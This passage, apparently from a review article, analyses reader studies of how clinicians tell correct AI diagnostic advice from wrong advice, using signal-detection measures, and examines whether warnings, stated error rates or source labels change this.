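This result is consistent with the findings of Berger and colleagues, whose two bowel datasets are these same data. Anyone with a d' above zero follows correct advice more often than wrong advice, as people in the pooled data did (34% against 20%). Reverberi and colleagues asked whether endoscopists can tell correct advice from wrong advice at all. A clinician can do that and still not do it well enough to beat a simple alternative, which is what Berger and colleagues tested.

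The endoscopists also took the AI's advice much more often than the clinicians in Berger and colleagues' pooled data. The counts in Reverberi and colleagues' tables add up to about 1,047 switches to the AI's diagnosis in 1,524 disagreements, or 69%, compared with about 29% in the pooled data. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Berger and colleagues treated every "uncertain" diagnosis as an error, but the gap is wide. The AI was right in about 85% of the cases in which endoscopists thought it had given a definite answer, so even someone who could not tell right advice from wrong would have improved by following it this often. The rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the endoscopists could tell the difference, and the difference between 3.48 and 1.85 is better evidence.

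### Barrett's oesophagus and the eardrum

Two more recent reader studies report enough detail to work out both rates for disagreement cases, and they come out far apart.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists judged 96 videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. In 310 of the 1,034 pairs of decisions in the paper's table, the endoscopist's answer without AI differed from the AI's. The endoscopists switched to the AI's answer in 86 of the 240 disagreements where it was right and in 20 of the 70 where it was wrong.

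Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, showed 100 eardrum images to 13 ear specialists and trainees in Seoul, who classified each as one of two diseases or neither. Three months later, they read the images again with the AI's diagnosis. Their first answer had differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and they accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those (79.2%). The AI was right in 379 of the 395 and wrong in 16.

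Yi and colleagues report that 33 of the 104 rejections ended in a correct final diagnosis. In the other 71, the clinician may have rejected either correct or wrong advice, so the rates can only be given as ranges. The AI misdiagnosed 5 of the 100 images, so at most 65 readings had wrong advice, which keeps the ranges fairly narrow.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
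| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Roser and colleagues, Barrett's oesophagus | 36% | 29% | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Yi and colleagues, eardrum | 84–87% | 25–33% | 1.5–1.8 | −0.3 to −0.2 |

*(All d' and c values are arithmetic from the published rates or counts.)*

The Barrett's endoscopists barely distinguished right AI advice from wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they sided with it in 36% of the 240 cases where it was right and 29% of the 70 where it was wrong. With so few wrong cases, that difference could be chance. They finished with the right answer in 136 of the 310 disagreements, while always siding with the AI would have made them right in 240. In interviews, they often could not say why they had disregarded its advice, except that it "did not feel right".

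The ear clinicians did much better, but several features of the study favoured them. Yi and colleagues used only images on which two experienced specialists had independently agreed, so many of the answers may have been clear once pointed out. The median reading took 3 seconds, so clinicians could easily have made slips that a second look would correct. All the wrong advice concerned the same five images, so the rate of wrong acceptance could have been very different if the errors on two of them had been harder to recognise.

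The study also had no second reading without AI. Clinicians who look at the same image three months apart don't always give the same answer, and 33 diagnoses went from correct to wrong even though the AI had agreed with the first answer. Some of the 379 apparent acceptances of correct advice must be changes that would have happened without the AI's advice.

### Agreement that would have happened anyway

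Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) included the missing comparison in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant followed each conversation and produced a list of likely diagnoses. The software showed the doctor this list in 140 randomly assigned consultations and hid it in the other 120.

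When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where the doctor could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) where it was hidden. Doctors and the AI received the same misleading story from the patient and often reached the same wrong diagnosis.

So visible advice accounts for perhaps 17 of the 57 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .09), and the adjusted 95% interval runs from a reduction of 2.7 points to an increase of 36.8. The wrong suggestions may therefore have had no effect, or they may have misled doctors in more than a third of these consultations.

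The counts for correct suggestions matter as much, though the paper discusses them less. Doctors agreed with a correct suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations when they could see it (82%) and 47 of 73 when they could not (64%). Showing the advice raised agreement by about 18 points when it was right and 16 when it was wrong, but without seeing it, fewer doctors would have disagreed with a correct suggestion than with a wrong one. Among those who would have disagreed, seeing the advice persuaded roughly half when it was correct and just over a quarter when it was wrong. These proportions give a d' of about 0.6, not far from that in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, though with so few consultations the true value could easily be zero or well above 1.

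### Where the discrimination comes from

A clinician who disagrees with an AI can draw on her own reading of the case and on what she infers from how the AI presents its answer. Reverberi and colleagues measured both by asking the endoscopists how sure they were of each diagnosis and how certain the AI's answer seemed.

They were right more often when they were more confident. In the first session, they were right on 64% of the growths when they had very low confidence and 85% when they had very high confidence. They gave their confidence only a little weight when deciding whether to follow the AI. When it disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its diagnosis 70% of the time if they had very low confidence in that answer and 60% of the time if they had very high confidence.

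The AI's apparent confidence made a far bigger difference. The system displayed no confidence score, but its label for a growth could change or disappear as the video played, and the endoscopists seem to have taken this as a sign of uncertainty about that growth. When they rated the AI's confidence as very low, it was right 67% of the time and they followed it in 28% of disagreements. When they rated it as very high, the AI was right 91% of the time and they followed it in 89%. Hindsight may explain part of this pattern, because they rated the AI's confidence in the same session in which they decided whether to follow it, and someone who has just accepted an answer may remember it as a confident one.

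A serious weakness of the clinician's own reading as a check on AI is that it tends to fail on the same cases. Berger and colleagues' second readers never saw the AI's answer, yet in disagreements they were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong. If the cases the AI got wrong were no harder than others for people, these figures should be about equal. Among the Barrett's endoscopists, too, those who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice had started with low confidence, at 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 9. The AI also had difficulty with these videos, and its markings on them were often unstable.

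#### Does expertise help?

If clinicians tell right from wrong advice by reading the case well, experts should be better at it. The mammography experiment described earlier, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), fits this expectation. They divided their radiologists into three levels of experience. All three groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 19.8% correctly, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

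Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures can overstate how often readers accepted wrong advice, because a reader who rejects a wrong BI-RADS category can still choose another wrong one. The session also opened with a run of correct suggestions, which may have made the radiologists less vigilant. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, classifies findings from simulated reading experiments like this one as signals for further research, not demonstrated effects.

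In the eardrum study, the most junior group was again the worst at telling right advice from wrong:

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 76–79% | 13–15% | 1.7–1.9 |
| 5 senior residents | 90–94% | 20–26% | 1.9–2.4 |
| 5 junior residents | 82–85% | 36–53% | 0.8–1.4 |

The professors accepted wrong advice least often, but they also rejected more correct advice than the senior residents did. With the AI's help, their accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 93.8% for the senior residents. The professors told right advice from wrong about as well as the senior residents, but their threshold for accepting advice was too strict for an AI that was right on 95 images in 100.

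Other results conflict with the idea that experts are better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The four experts in the Barrett's study accepted 16 of 57 correct pieces of advice and 5 of 18 wrong ones, or 28% of each. Four people are too few to prove much, but Reverberi and colleagues studied ten experts and found that wrong advice hurt experts more than non-experts, while correct advice helped experts slightly less. Berger and colleagues sorted participants by unaided accuracy and found no systematic difference between high and low performers in how they used advice.

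Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found similarly mixed results. Ten of the studies examined how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI recommendations. Five found that experts followed them less often, and five found no clear relationship. Experts could follow AI advice less often just because they have a higher threshold for accepting any of it, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Only two of the 45 studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice specifically.

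Some of this conflict probably comes from the choice of cases. Dratsch and colleagues counted every mammogram, including those an expert could read correctly at once. An analysis limited to disagreements covers a different set of cases for each reader. A junior doctor's first answers include careless and elementary mistakes, which she may recognise as soon as the AI gives another answer. An expert makes few of those, so when she disagrees with a correct AI, the case is more often one that fools experts, and looking at it again will not help her much. She can therefore be more accurate than the junior doctor across all cases and still be no better at judging who is right when she and the AI disagree.

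The expert endoscopists' results have another possible explanation. Reverberi and colleagues found that the experts were especially willing to accept a wrong "adenoma", and suggest that they were trying not to miss one. As in the earlier "tumour" and "clear" example, that calls for a different threshold for each label, and combining both labels in one calculation makes discrimination look worse than it is. The combined figures don't show how much of the experts' apparent weakness comes from this, but separate rates for each label would.

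### What records from routine use can show

All of these figures come from experiments on archived or simulated cases. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings. Hospitals that use AI could in principle supply the missing data, since their software can record each output and what the clinician did with it.

Such records give a reliable overall rate of overriding, and they can reveal whether it changes over time or differs between departments. But the rate of overriding contains almost no information about discrimination. Suppose an AI is right on 900 films in 1,000 and two radiologists each override it 200 times. The first rejects 80 of the 100 wrong labels and 120 of the correct ones. The second overrides at random, and so rejects 20 wrong labels and 180 correct ones. If there are only two possible labels, the first finishes with 140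 errors and the second with 260. Their override rates are identical. (Both do worse than the AI alone, which makes 100.)

A hospital needs the reference diagnosis to tell whether the AI's advice was right, and in ordinary care it often never gets one. Whether it does depends on what the clinician decided. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans as "tumour" and 60 of the flags are right. The radiologist accepts 70 flags and orders biopsies, which confirm 50 tumours. She dismisses the other 30 without a biopsy, although 10 of those patients have a tumour. Soon afterwards, the record contains 50 confirmed tumours, all of which she accepted. Her hit rate, the share of correct flags she accepted, therefore appears to be 100%, when it is really 50 out of 60, or 83%.

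Follow-up reveals some of what the first record does not show. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support, then counted the cancers found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This comparison can show whether a screening programme misses more cancers when it uses AI. To learn whether radiologists had wrongly overridden the AI on those women, the researchers would also have to check, for each case, what the AI had marked and how the radiologist responded.

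Ordinary records also usually leave out the clinician's first impression, so they can't show whether she accepted the AI's advice or would have made the same decision without it. They usually include no cases in which the advice was hidden, either. Cusacovich and colleagues used such cases to estimate how much of the agreement between clinicians and the AI was caused by the AI.

Clinicians may not learn much from their own patients' outcomes either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to treat 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or slightly sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The researchers analysed data from 105 physicians, who learned after every decision whether the patient had recovered.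 The physicians still generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the outcomes that the labels were wrong.

Their own treatment choices can help explain why. Suppose a physician believes the labels and treats 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients but only 15 of the 30 others. On average, 18 of the first group and 13.5 of the second will recover. The AI appears to have been right only because she gave the drug to more of the first group. A hospital that audited its AI by comparing outcomes between the two labels would make the same mistake unless it made the comparison separately for treated and untreated patients.

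A hospital that wanted both rates could draw a random sample of accepted and overridden outputs and have experts establish the diagnosis for each, without telling them what the AI or the clinician had concluded. The sample must include accepted outputs because a clinician who makes the same error as the AI won't override it. The sample would also have to be large. If the AI is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, 1,000 outputs would include only about 50 wrong ones, fewer than the 70 in the Barrett's study.

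## Experiments that change what clinicians believe about the AI

Researchers have changed what clinicians believe about an AI without changing its advice. They have shown radiologists videos about the pitfalls of AI, told family doctors how well an algorithm performs, and presented the same advice as coming from a machine or from a colleague. None of this is information about the patient, so by the earlier argument it should change the clinician's threshold but not her discrimination. Few of these studies report both rates needed to test that.

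### Videos about the strengths and pitfalls of AI

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) came close to testing a warning on clinicians. The researchers recruited 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe, and asked each to give a BI-RADS category to both breasts on 15 mammograms. A suggestion was available for each breast, 30 in all, but appeared only if the radiologist pressed a button, which happened in 84% of the tasks. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves but told the radiologists that a real AI had produced them. They made 8 of the 30 wrong, 6 by one category and 2 by two. Half of the errors were too high and half too low.

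Some of the radiologists first watched a video in which authorities on medical AI talked about such tools. One version covered their effectiveness and potential, another their pitfalls and limitations, and a third covered both. A control group watched nothing. (The remaining radiologists took part in a parallel study with three groups, which varied the explanations that came with each suggestion.)

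The four groups did not differ significantly in their diagnostic errors. Across both studies, radiologists chose the right category for 78% of breasts when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues conclude that the videos had a limited effect and could not overcome the influence of the suggestions.

The article's main text doesn't report acceptance rates for the separate groups, so it doesn't show how the pitfalls video affected wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. Both rates can be calculated for the whole sample from the published percentages. Radiologists agreed with 78% of the correct suggestions, and 23% of all the suggestions they agreed with were wrong, which means they agreed with about 64% of the wrong ones. Those rates give a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6. They include answers that the radiologists would have given anyway, but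 there is still plenty of room for a warning to improve them.

A null result from this sample is weak evidence that the videos did nothing. If the researchers divided the 92 radiologists evenly among the seven groups, about 13 watched each video, and together those 13 scored about 105 breasts with a wrong suggestion. A comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in wrong acceptance only if the true difference is at least about 19 percentage points. The difference must be larger if some radiologists are consistently more trusting than others, which is likely. For wrong rejections, the same chance of detection requires a true difference of at least about 10 points.

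If the pitfalls video raised the acceptance threshold by 0.3, agreement with wrong suggestions would fall from 64% to 53%, and agreement with correct ones from 78% to 68%. The study would probably have missed the first drop and might well have missed the second.

The measure of error may also have hidden an effect of the videos. The article reports a mean error of 0.05 BI-RADS categories for radiologists with little experience of AI and 0.06 for those with more. But 36% of all scores were wrong by at least one category, so the averages could be that small only if scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. If the researchers compared the video groups on the same measure, a video that reduced both kinds of error equally would have left the average unchanged.

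Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also traced how radiologists reached right and wrong scores, and here they did find some differences between the video groups. About a quarter of the scores that were too low came from radiologists who had opened a correct suggestion and wrongly rejected it by scoring lower. Of these, 96% came from people who had not seen the positive video, compared with the 86% or so expected from seven equal groups. Praise for AI may therefore have made radiologists less inclined to reject correct advice. Some radiologists in every group recognized wrong suggestions, with no sign that the pitfalls video helped more of them do so. These findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked at many routes and, with about 13 people in a group, one or two stubborn radiologists can produce a pattern.

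They attribute the weak effect to the fact that 71% of the radiologists had never used AI or its predecessor, computer-aided detection, but knew the reading task well. They argue that a general talk about such tools had less influence than the image, the heatmap and the suggestion on the screen. This explanation is plausible and would apply to many warnings.

### Whether the AI's result stays on the record

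A radiologist who overrules an AI may worry about how this will look later. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether that worry affects her decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and said for each whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each film came with the label "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from an AI. The labels were the same in all three sessions, and 12 of the 90 were wrong. In one of these sessions the researchers said the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another they said the results would be deleted. In the last session the results stayed in the file and a box also marked the suspicious area on every film labelled "abnormal".

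The researchers excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story. The other five made these errors on the films with wrong labels:

| | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers on 4 films wrongly labelled "normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Needless follow-up on 8 films wrongly labelled "abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

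The wrong labels did a great deal of harm whatever the radiologists believed about the file, though slightly less when they believed the result would be deleted. That belief lowered needless follow-up from 86.0% to 80.5%, a statistically significant drop (P = .03). Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, which was not significant (P = .13). With five radiologists each reading eight films, the drop in needless follow-up amounts to only about two of 40 decisions. The drop in missed cancers is about one decision in 20.

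Both changes suggest less reliance on the AI. If radiologists had only become more afraid of missing a cancer, they would have ordered more scans, including more needless follow-ups. So if the pattern is more than noise, it is consistent with a higher threshold for accepting the AI's labels.

Bernstein and colleagues' article does not compare "kept" with "deleted" on films with correct labels, so it does not show whether deletion also led radiologists to reject more correct labels. They report that radiologists were more accurate on these films in every AI session than without AI, and they leave the full figures to a supplement. The comparison matters because many more films had correct labels than wrong ones. The five radiologists made 390 decisions on correct labels. If deletion led them to reject just one more correct label in every hundred, the four extra errors would cancel the three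 or four wrong acceptances it avoided.

This experiment changed what the radiologists stood to lose by disagreeing with the AI, but did not really change what they believed about its accuracy. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing feels legally safe when the AI's result is on file. In the earlier formula for the best threshold, that increases the loss from a rejection and so lowers the threshold. Nobody in the study faced a real lawsuit, so the effect in a hospital could be larger.

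The study also does not test the effect of disclosing an error rate, because all the radiologists received the same information. Before every session with AI, the researchers told them that the program had an "area under the curve" above 0.85. The area under the curve is the chance that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. The simulated AI's actual value was 0.87. The study does show that radiologists who knew the system was imperfect still went along with many of its mistakes.

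The box worked better than deletion. It reduced missed cancers on films the AI had wrongly called normal from 33.0% to 20.7% (P = .04), and it also led radiologists to follow up more of the cancers that the AI had labelled correctly (P < .001). Together, these changes suggest better discrimination. The drop in missed cancers is surprising because those films had no box, since the AI had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other films saved radiologists effort that they could spend searching the films without boxes. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice may have contributed.

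### The same advice under a different name

A cleaner way to isolate belief is to keep the information identical and change only its stated source. *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) did this with 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. Each read six short descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of a bacterial infection, and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. The physicians then received a positive or negative result and could revise both answers. They were randomly assigned to receive results from either a urine dipstick, which they use all the time, or a hypothetical AI tool that predicts the laboratory result. Both were described as giving a positive result in 80% of patients with an infection and a negative result in 60% of patients without one.

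The dipstick changed the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI changed them by 7.6 points (41%) less. Physicians kept their estimate unchanged in 17.3% of the AI cases, compared with 6.4% of the dipstick cases. Roughly a third of the physicians in effect ignored the AI tool. This third resembled their colleagues in clinical practice and prescribing, but their clinics used less technology.

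The physicians were probably responding to the name and not to the overlap between the tool's evidence and their own. They knew that the tool drew on the patient's history, part of which they had already read in the description, and evidence should be given less weight the second time it is used. But Huang and colleagues later showed the physicians a dipstick and an AI result together, and told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Those physicians moved their estimates almost exactly as much as the ones who believed the two results were independent. People who overlook a stated overlap are unlikely to have adjusted for a subtler one.

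A more plausible explanation is that physicians had years of experience with dipsticks but only the researchers' word for the AI's accuracy. On average, they guessed that a dipstick detects 76% of infections and correctly clears 50% of patients without an infection, so the figures they were given for the dipstick were not very surprising. Discounting an unfamiliar tool until it has proved itself is reasonable, but it is still a belief about the source, and it made physicians less willing to act on the result.

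The experiment does not measure how often physicians wrongly accepted or rejected a result. The patients were fictitious and the researchers assigned positive and negative results at random, so no result was right or wrong. At the stated accuracy, a positive result should raise a 50% probability of infection to 67%, and a negative one should lower it to 25%. A physician who ignored every negative result for such patients, without further evidence, would therefore discard three correct results for every wrong one.

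The physicians were more sceptical of the AI's negative results than of its positive ones, although the negative results were more reliable. They adjusted their estimates by about the right amount after a positive AI result but too little after a negative one, a mistake they did not make with the dipstick. They also prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, while prescribing after a positive result did not depend on which test it came from.

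#### When radiologists can look for themselves

The stated source of the advice mattered much less in an experiment where the doctors could examine the evidence. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written findings and a diagnosis prepared by human experts. About half of the participants read that this advice came from an AI, and the others read that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received six accurate pieces of advice and two inaccurate ones.

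The radiologists thought less of the advice when they believed an AI had given it, but the other physicians did not. The stated source had no significant effect on either group's diagnoses. Whatever the stated source, radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians performed 38% better.

This study bears on both rates. If the AI label had raised the radiologists' threshold for accepting advice, they would have done worse with accurate advice and better with inaccurate advice. Gaube and colleagues tested for this pattern and did not find it in either group. But the estimates are imprecise, and for the radiologists the 95% interval includes a change in the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of about 2.2. Each person received only two inaccurate pieces of advice, so a moderate shift could have gone unnoticed.

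Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis on both films with inaccurate advice, and Gaube and colleagues call these doctors "susceptible". Another 28% got both right. The average radiologist was wrong on about half of such films, and these results are close to what chance would produce if every radiologist were equally likely to get each film right or wrong, with 25% getting both wrong and 25% both right. Some radiologists may be credulous and others critical, but two films each are also too few to identify them.

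The tasks differ in at least two ways that might explain why the label swayed Danish family doctors but not North American radiologists. First, the Danish doctors gave probabilities, which can shift by a few points, while a diagnosis either changes or stays the same, so slight distrust is easier to see in the Danish data. Second, a reader of a short case description has nothing further to inspect, but a radiologist who doubts the advice can look at the film again, and if that settles the matter, the supposed author of the advice makes little difference.

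*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up experiment in which all the advice was correct, so it could not measure how often physicians accept wrong advice. The AI label appeared to help. On films without markings, it multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.1 (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6). On films where the relevant area was marked, the same statistical model implies a factor of only about 1.2. The gains were 4.2 percentage points for the internal and emergency physicians and 3.2 for the radiologists, and neither was significant on its own. Taken at face value, the label reduced wrong rejections. But if it did so by making physicians readier to accept any advice labeled "AI", they would also have accepted more wrong advice had they been given any.

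### Telling family doctors how well an algorithm performs

At least one study has directly tested an error-rate disclosure on clinicians, although the disclosure was favourable. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, showed 157 general practitioners (GPs) in England 20 descriptions of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and said how likely they were to make an urgent referral. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their answers. The GPs were not told that the algorithm was QCancer, a risk calculator used in some British practices.

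Before they began, half of the GPs read a short account of the algorithm. It said that researchers had developed the algorithm on data from 2.5 million patients, and that it "discriminated correctly between cancer and non-cancer patients approximately 90% of the time". It explained that this meant the algorithm gave higher risk estimates to patients with cancer than to those without. The 90% figure is a ranking measure, like the one in Bernstein and colleagues' study, but a hurried GP could easily have misread it as meaning that nine in ten estimates are right.

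Kostopoulou and colleagues expected the account to make GPs more willing to follow the algorithm. It had no discernible effect on their decisions, but it did improve their opinion of the algorithm, as measured by a questionnaire at the end. Opinion and behaviour also differed among the radiologists who disparaged AI advice but used it just as much. A hospital that surveys its staff's trust in an AI therefore learns little about how often they follow it.

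This null result deserves more weight than the one from the videos, because the two groups had nearly 80 GPs each and made 3,140 judgements between them. The GPs could also have come to rely on the algorithm either more or less. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) analysed how far the same GPs shifted their risk estimates towards the algorithm's, and found that on average they gave it and their own judgement about equal weight.

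Even so, the experiment cannot show what disclosure does to wrong acceptances. The researchers planted no errors, and they counted a referral as appropriate if the algorithm put the patient's risk at 3% or more, the threshold in the national guideline. By this standard the algorithm is always right, so accepting its estimate never counts as an error, and a GP who overruled it for good reason would be marked wrong. Seeing the estimates multiplied the odds of a decision consistent with the threshold by 1.45, but this measures only a fall in wrong rejections.

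The Danish experiment suggests stated accuracy can matter. Huang and colleagues report that their physicians moved their estimates further when the stated accuracy was higher. The stated figures were the sensitivity and specificity of a single test result, which a physician can apply directly to the patient's probability. The British GPs read a general commendation and then saw 23 of the algorithm's estimates, including three for practice, next to their own. By the end, both groups had a fair amount of experience with the algorithm, so the account may have added little. The GPs' first estimates also moved closer to the algorithm's over the series, which suggests they were learning from the individual cases.

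None of this shows how clinicians respond when told that the AI is right less often than they think. Being told this should raise their threshold, whereas the British account could only lower it.

### Physicians who had learned to question AI

Physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did worse when a chatbot misled them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 such physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Their training went well beyond a one-line warning, covering what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors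 into three of the six.

Three assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound recommendations and 76.1% in the other.

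The average understates the effect of the flawed recommendations, because only half of the cases contained an error. If those recommendations did no harm in the three sound cases, then in the flawed cases the loss was about 28 points and the first-choice diagnosis was right about 62% of the time. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Because some physicians never opened the recommendations, the loss was probably greater still among those who read the flawed advice.

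So physicians can know that language models make mistakes, have practised looking for them, and still follow many of them. This study cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it and no untrained physicians faced the same errors. Untrained physicians might have lost more points, say 25, or fewer, say 10, because a course on using language models can also make people keener to use them.

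The control group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the 14 points combine the loss of help with the harm done by the errors. The score also does not separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. A physician in the control group who rejected a correct diagnosis lost marks just like one who had never thought of it.

#### A stated accuracy and a traffic light

In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For all the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. This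 group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Everyone in the treatment group saw both the benchmark figure, which is about the system, and the traffic light, which is about the individual case. If the lights tended to turn red on the flawed recommendations, they could have produced the whole gain, so this result isn't clear evidence that disclosing the benchmark figure helps.

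The gain could have occurred without any improvement in discrimination, because the AI was wrong in half of the cases, and clinicians can make more correct decisions with such an AI just by trusting it less. Take the clinician from the earlier example, with a d' of 1 and a threshold of −0.8. If half of the advice is wrong, she decides correctly in 64% of cases, and raising her threshold to 0 increases that to 69% without changing her discrimination. If the AI were right nine times in ten, the same change would reduce her correct decisions from 85% to 69%. A change that improves results in a trial with this many planted errors can therefore do harm in a clinic.

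Adding two groups, one that saw only the benchmark figure and one that saw only the traffic light, would show which part caused the effect. The researchers would also need to report results for the flawed and the sound cases separately.

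## Experiments with lay participants on warnings and stated error rates

Few studies of clinicians compare different messages and count both how often clinicians accept wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones, so the best tests of warnings use people without medical training. Researchers can recruit hundreds of them, randomise only the message, and insert as many AI errors as they need. But these participants have no patients and little at stake, which limits what a hospital can learn from the results.

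### A stated error rate in a simulated diagnosis

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, reported three experiments in which participants played clinicians looking for a fictitious disease in pictures of tissue. Each picture mixed dark and light cells in an 80/20, 70/30 or 60/40 split, and the more common colour determined whether the sample was positive or negative. Participants practised the task with feedback until they could do it, then classified 60 samples, each with a label from a simulated AI.

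The AI was wrong only on the ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light. It was right on the ten with 60% dark cells and 40% light, which should be about equally hard. Together, these 20 close samples give the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection.

The first experiment had 175 university students. All of them read that the system offered recommendations to help doctors. One group also read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, and another that 80% were correct. (The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded.)

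| Message | Errors when the advice was wrong | Errors when the advice was correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" (64 people) | 13% | 7% | 2.6 | −0.18 |
| "80% correct" (52 people) | 20% | 6% | 2.4 | −0.36 |
| No figure (59 people) | 29% | 5% | 2.2 | −0.55 |

*(d' and c are arithmetic on the group means for the close samples, not values that Vicente and Matute report.)*

Telling participants that the AI was "20% wrong" more than halved wrong acceptances compared with giving no figure, and raised wrong rejections only from 5% to 7%. If the message had only shifted the threshold for accepting an output, leaving d' at 2.2, the same fall in wrong acceptances should have raised wrong rejections to 14%. This is evidence that a statement about the whole system can do more than shift the threshold.

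Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% margin is roughly ±0.55 for the 0.4 rise in discrimination (d') and ±0.3 for the rise of nearly 0.4 in threshold (c). Participants who read "20% wrong" therefore very probably had a higher threshold, but may or may not have had better discrimination.

#### How the message could have improved discrimination

One possibility is that some participants had stopped examining the samples. Suppose a minority followed the AI on every close sample, while everyone else ignored it and misjudged 7% of each kind of sample. If that minority was 24% of the group with no figure, 14% of the "80% correct" group and 6% of the "20% wrong" group, the split would reproduce all six error rates in the table. The spread of individual results fits such a split reasonably well. In the group with no figure, the standard deviation was 37 percentage points around a mean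 of 29%, so a few people must have made most of the errors. If this explanation is right, the message led some people who would have followed the AI to judge the samples themselves.

The errors also rose significantly between the first and second halves of the AI-assisted samples in the group given no figure, while the "20% wrong" group stayed about as cautious as it had been at the start.

Inattention can't fully explain the errors, though. After the 60 samples, the researchers switched the AI off and had everyone classify 25 more. The group given no error rate still misclassified 19% of the samples on which the AI had been wrong and 3% of the mirror-image ones, compared with 7% and 5% in the "20% wrong" group. Participants who had only stopped looking should have done about equally well on both kinds without the AI. Some participants seem to have learned the AI's mistake as if it were the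 rule. Vicente and Matute call this inheriting the AI's bias, and their warnings were mainly meant to prevent it. However, the difference between the groups after the switch-off was not statistically significant in this experiment.

#### The people who knew the error rate best

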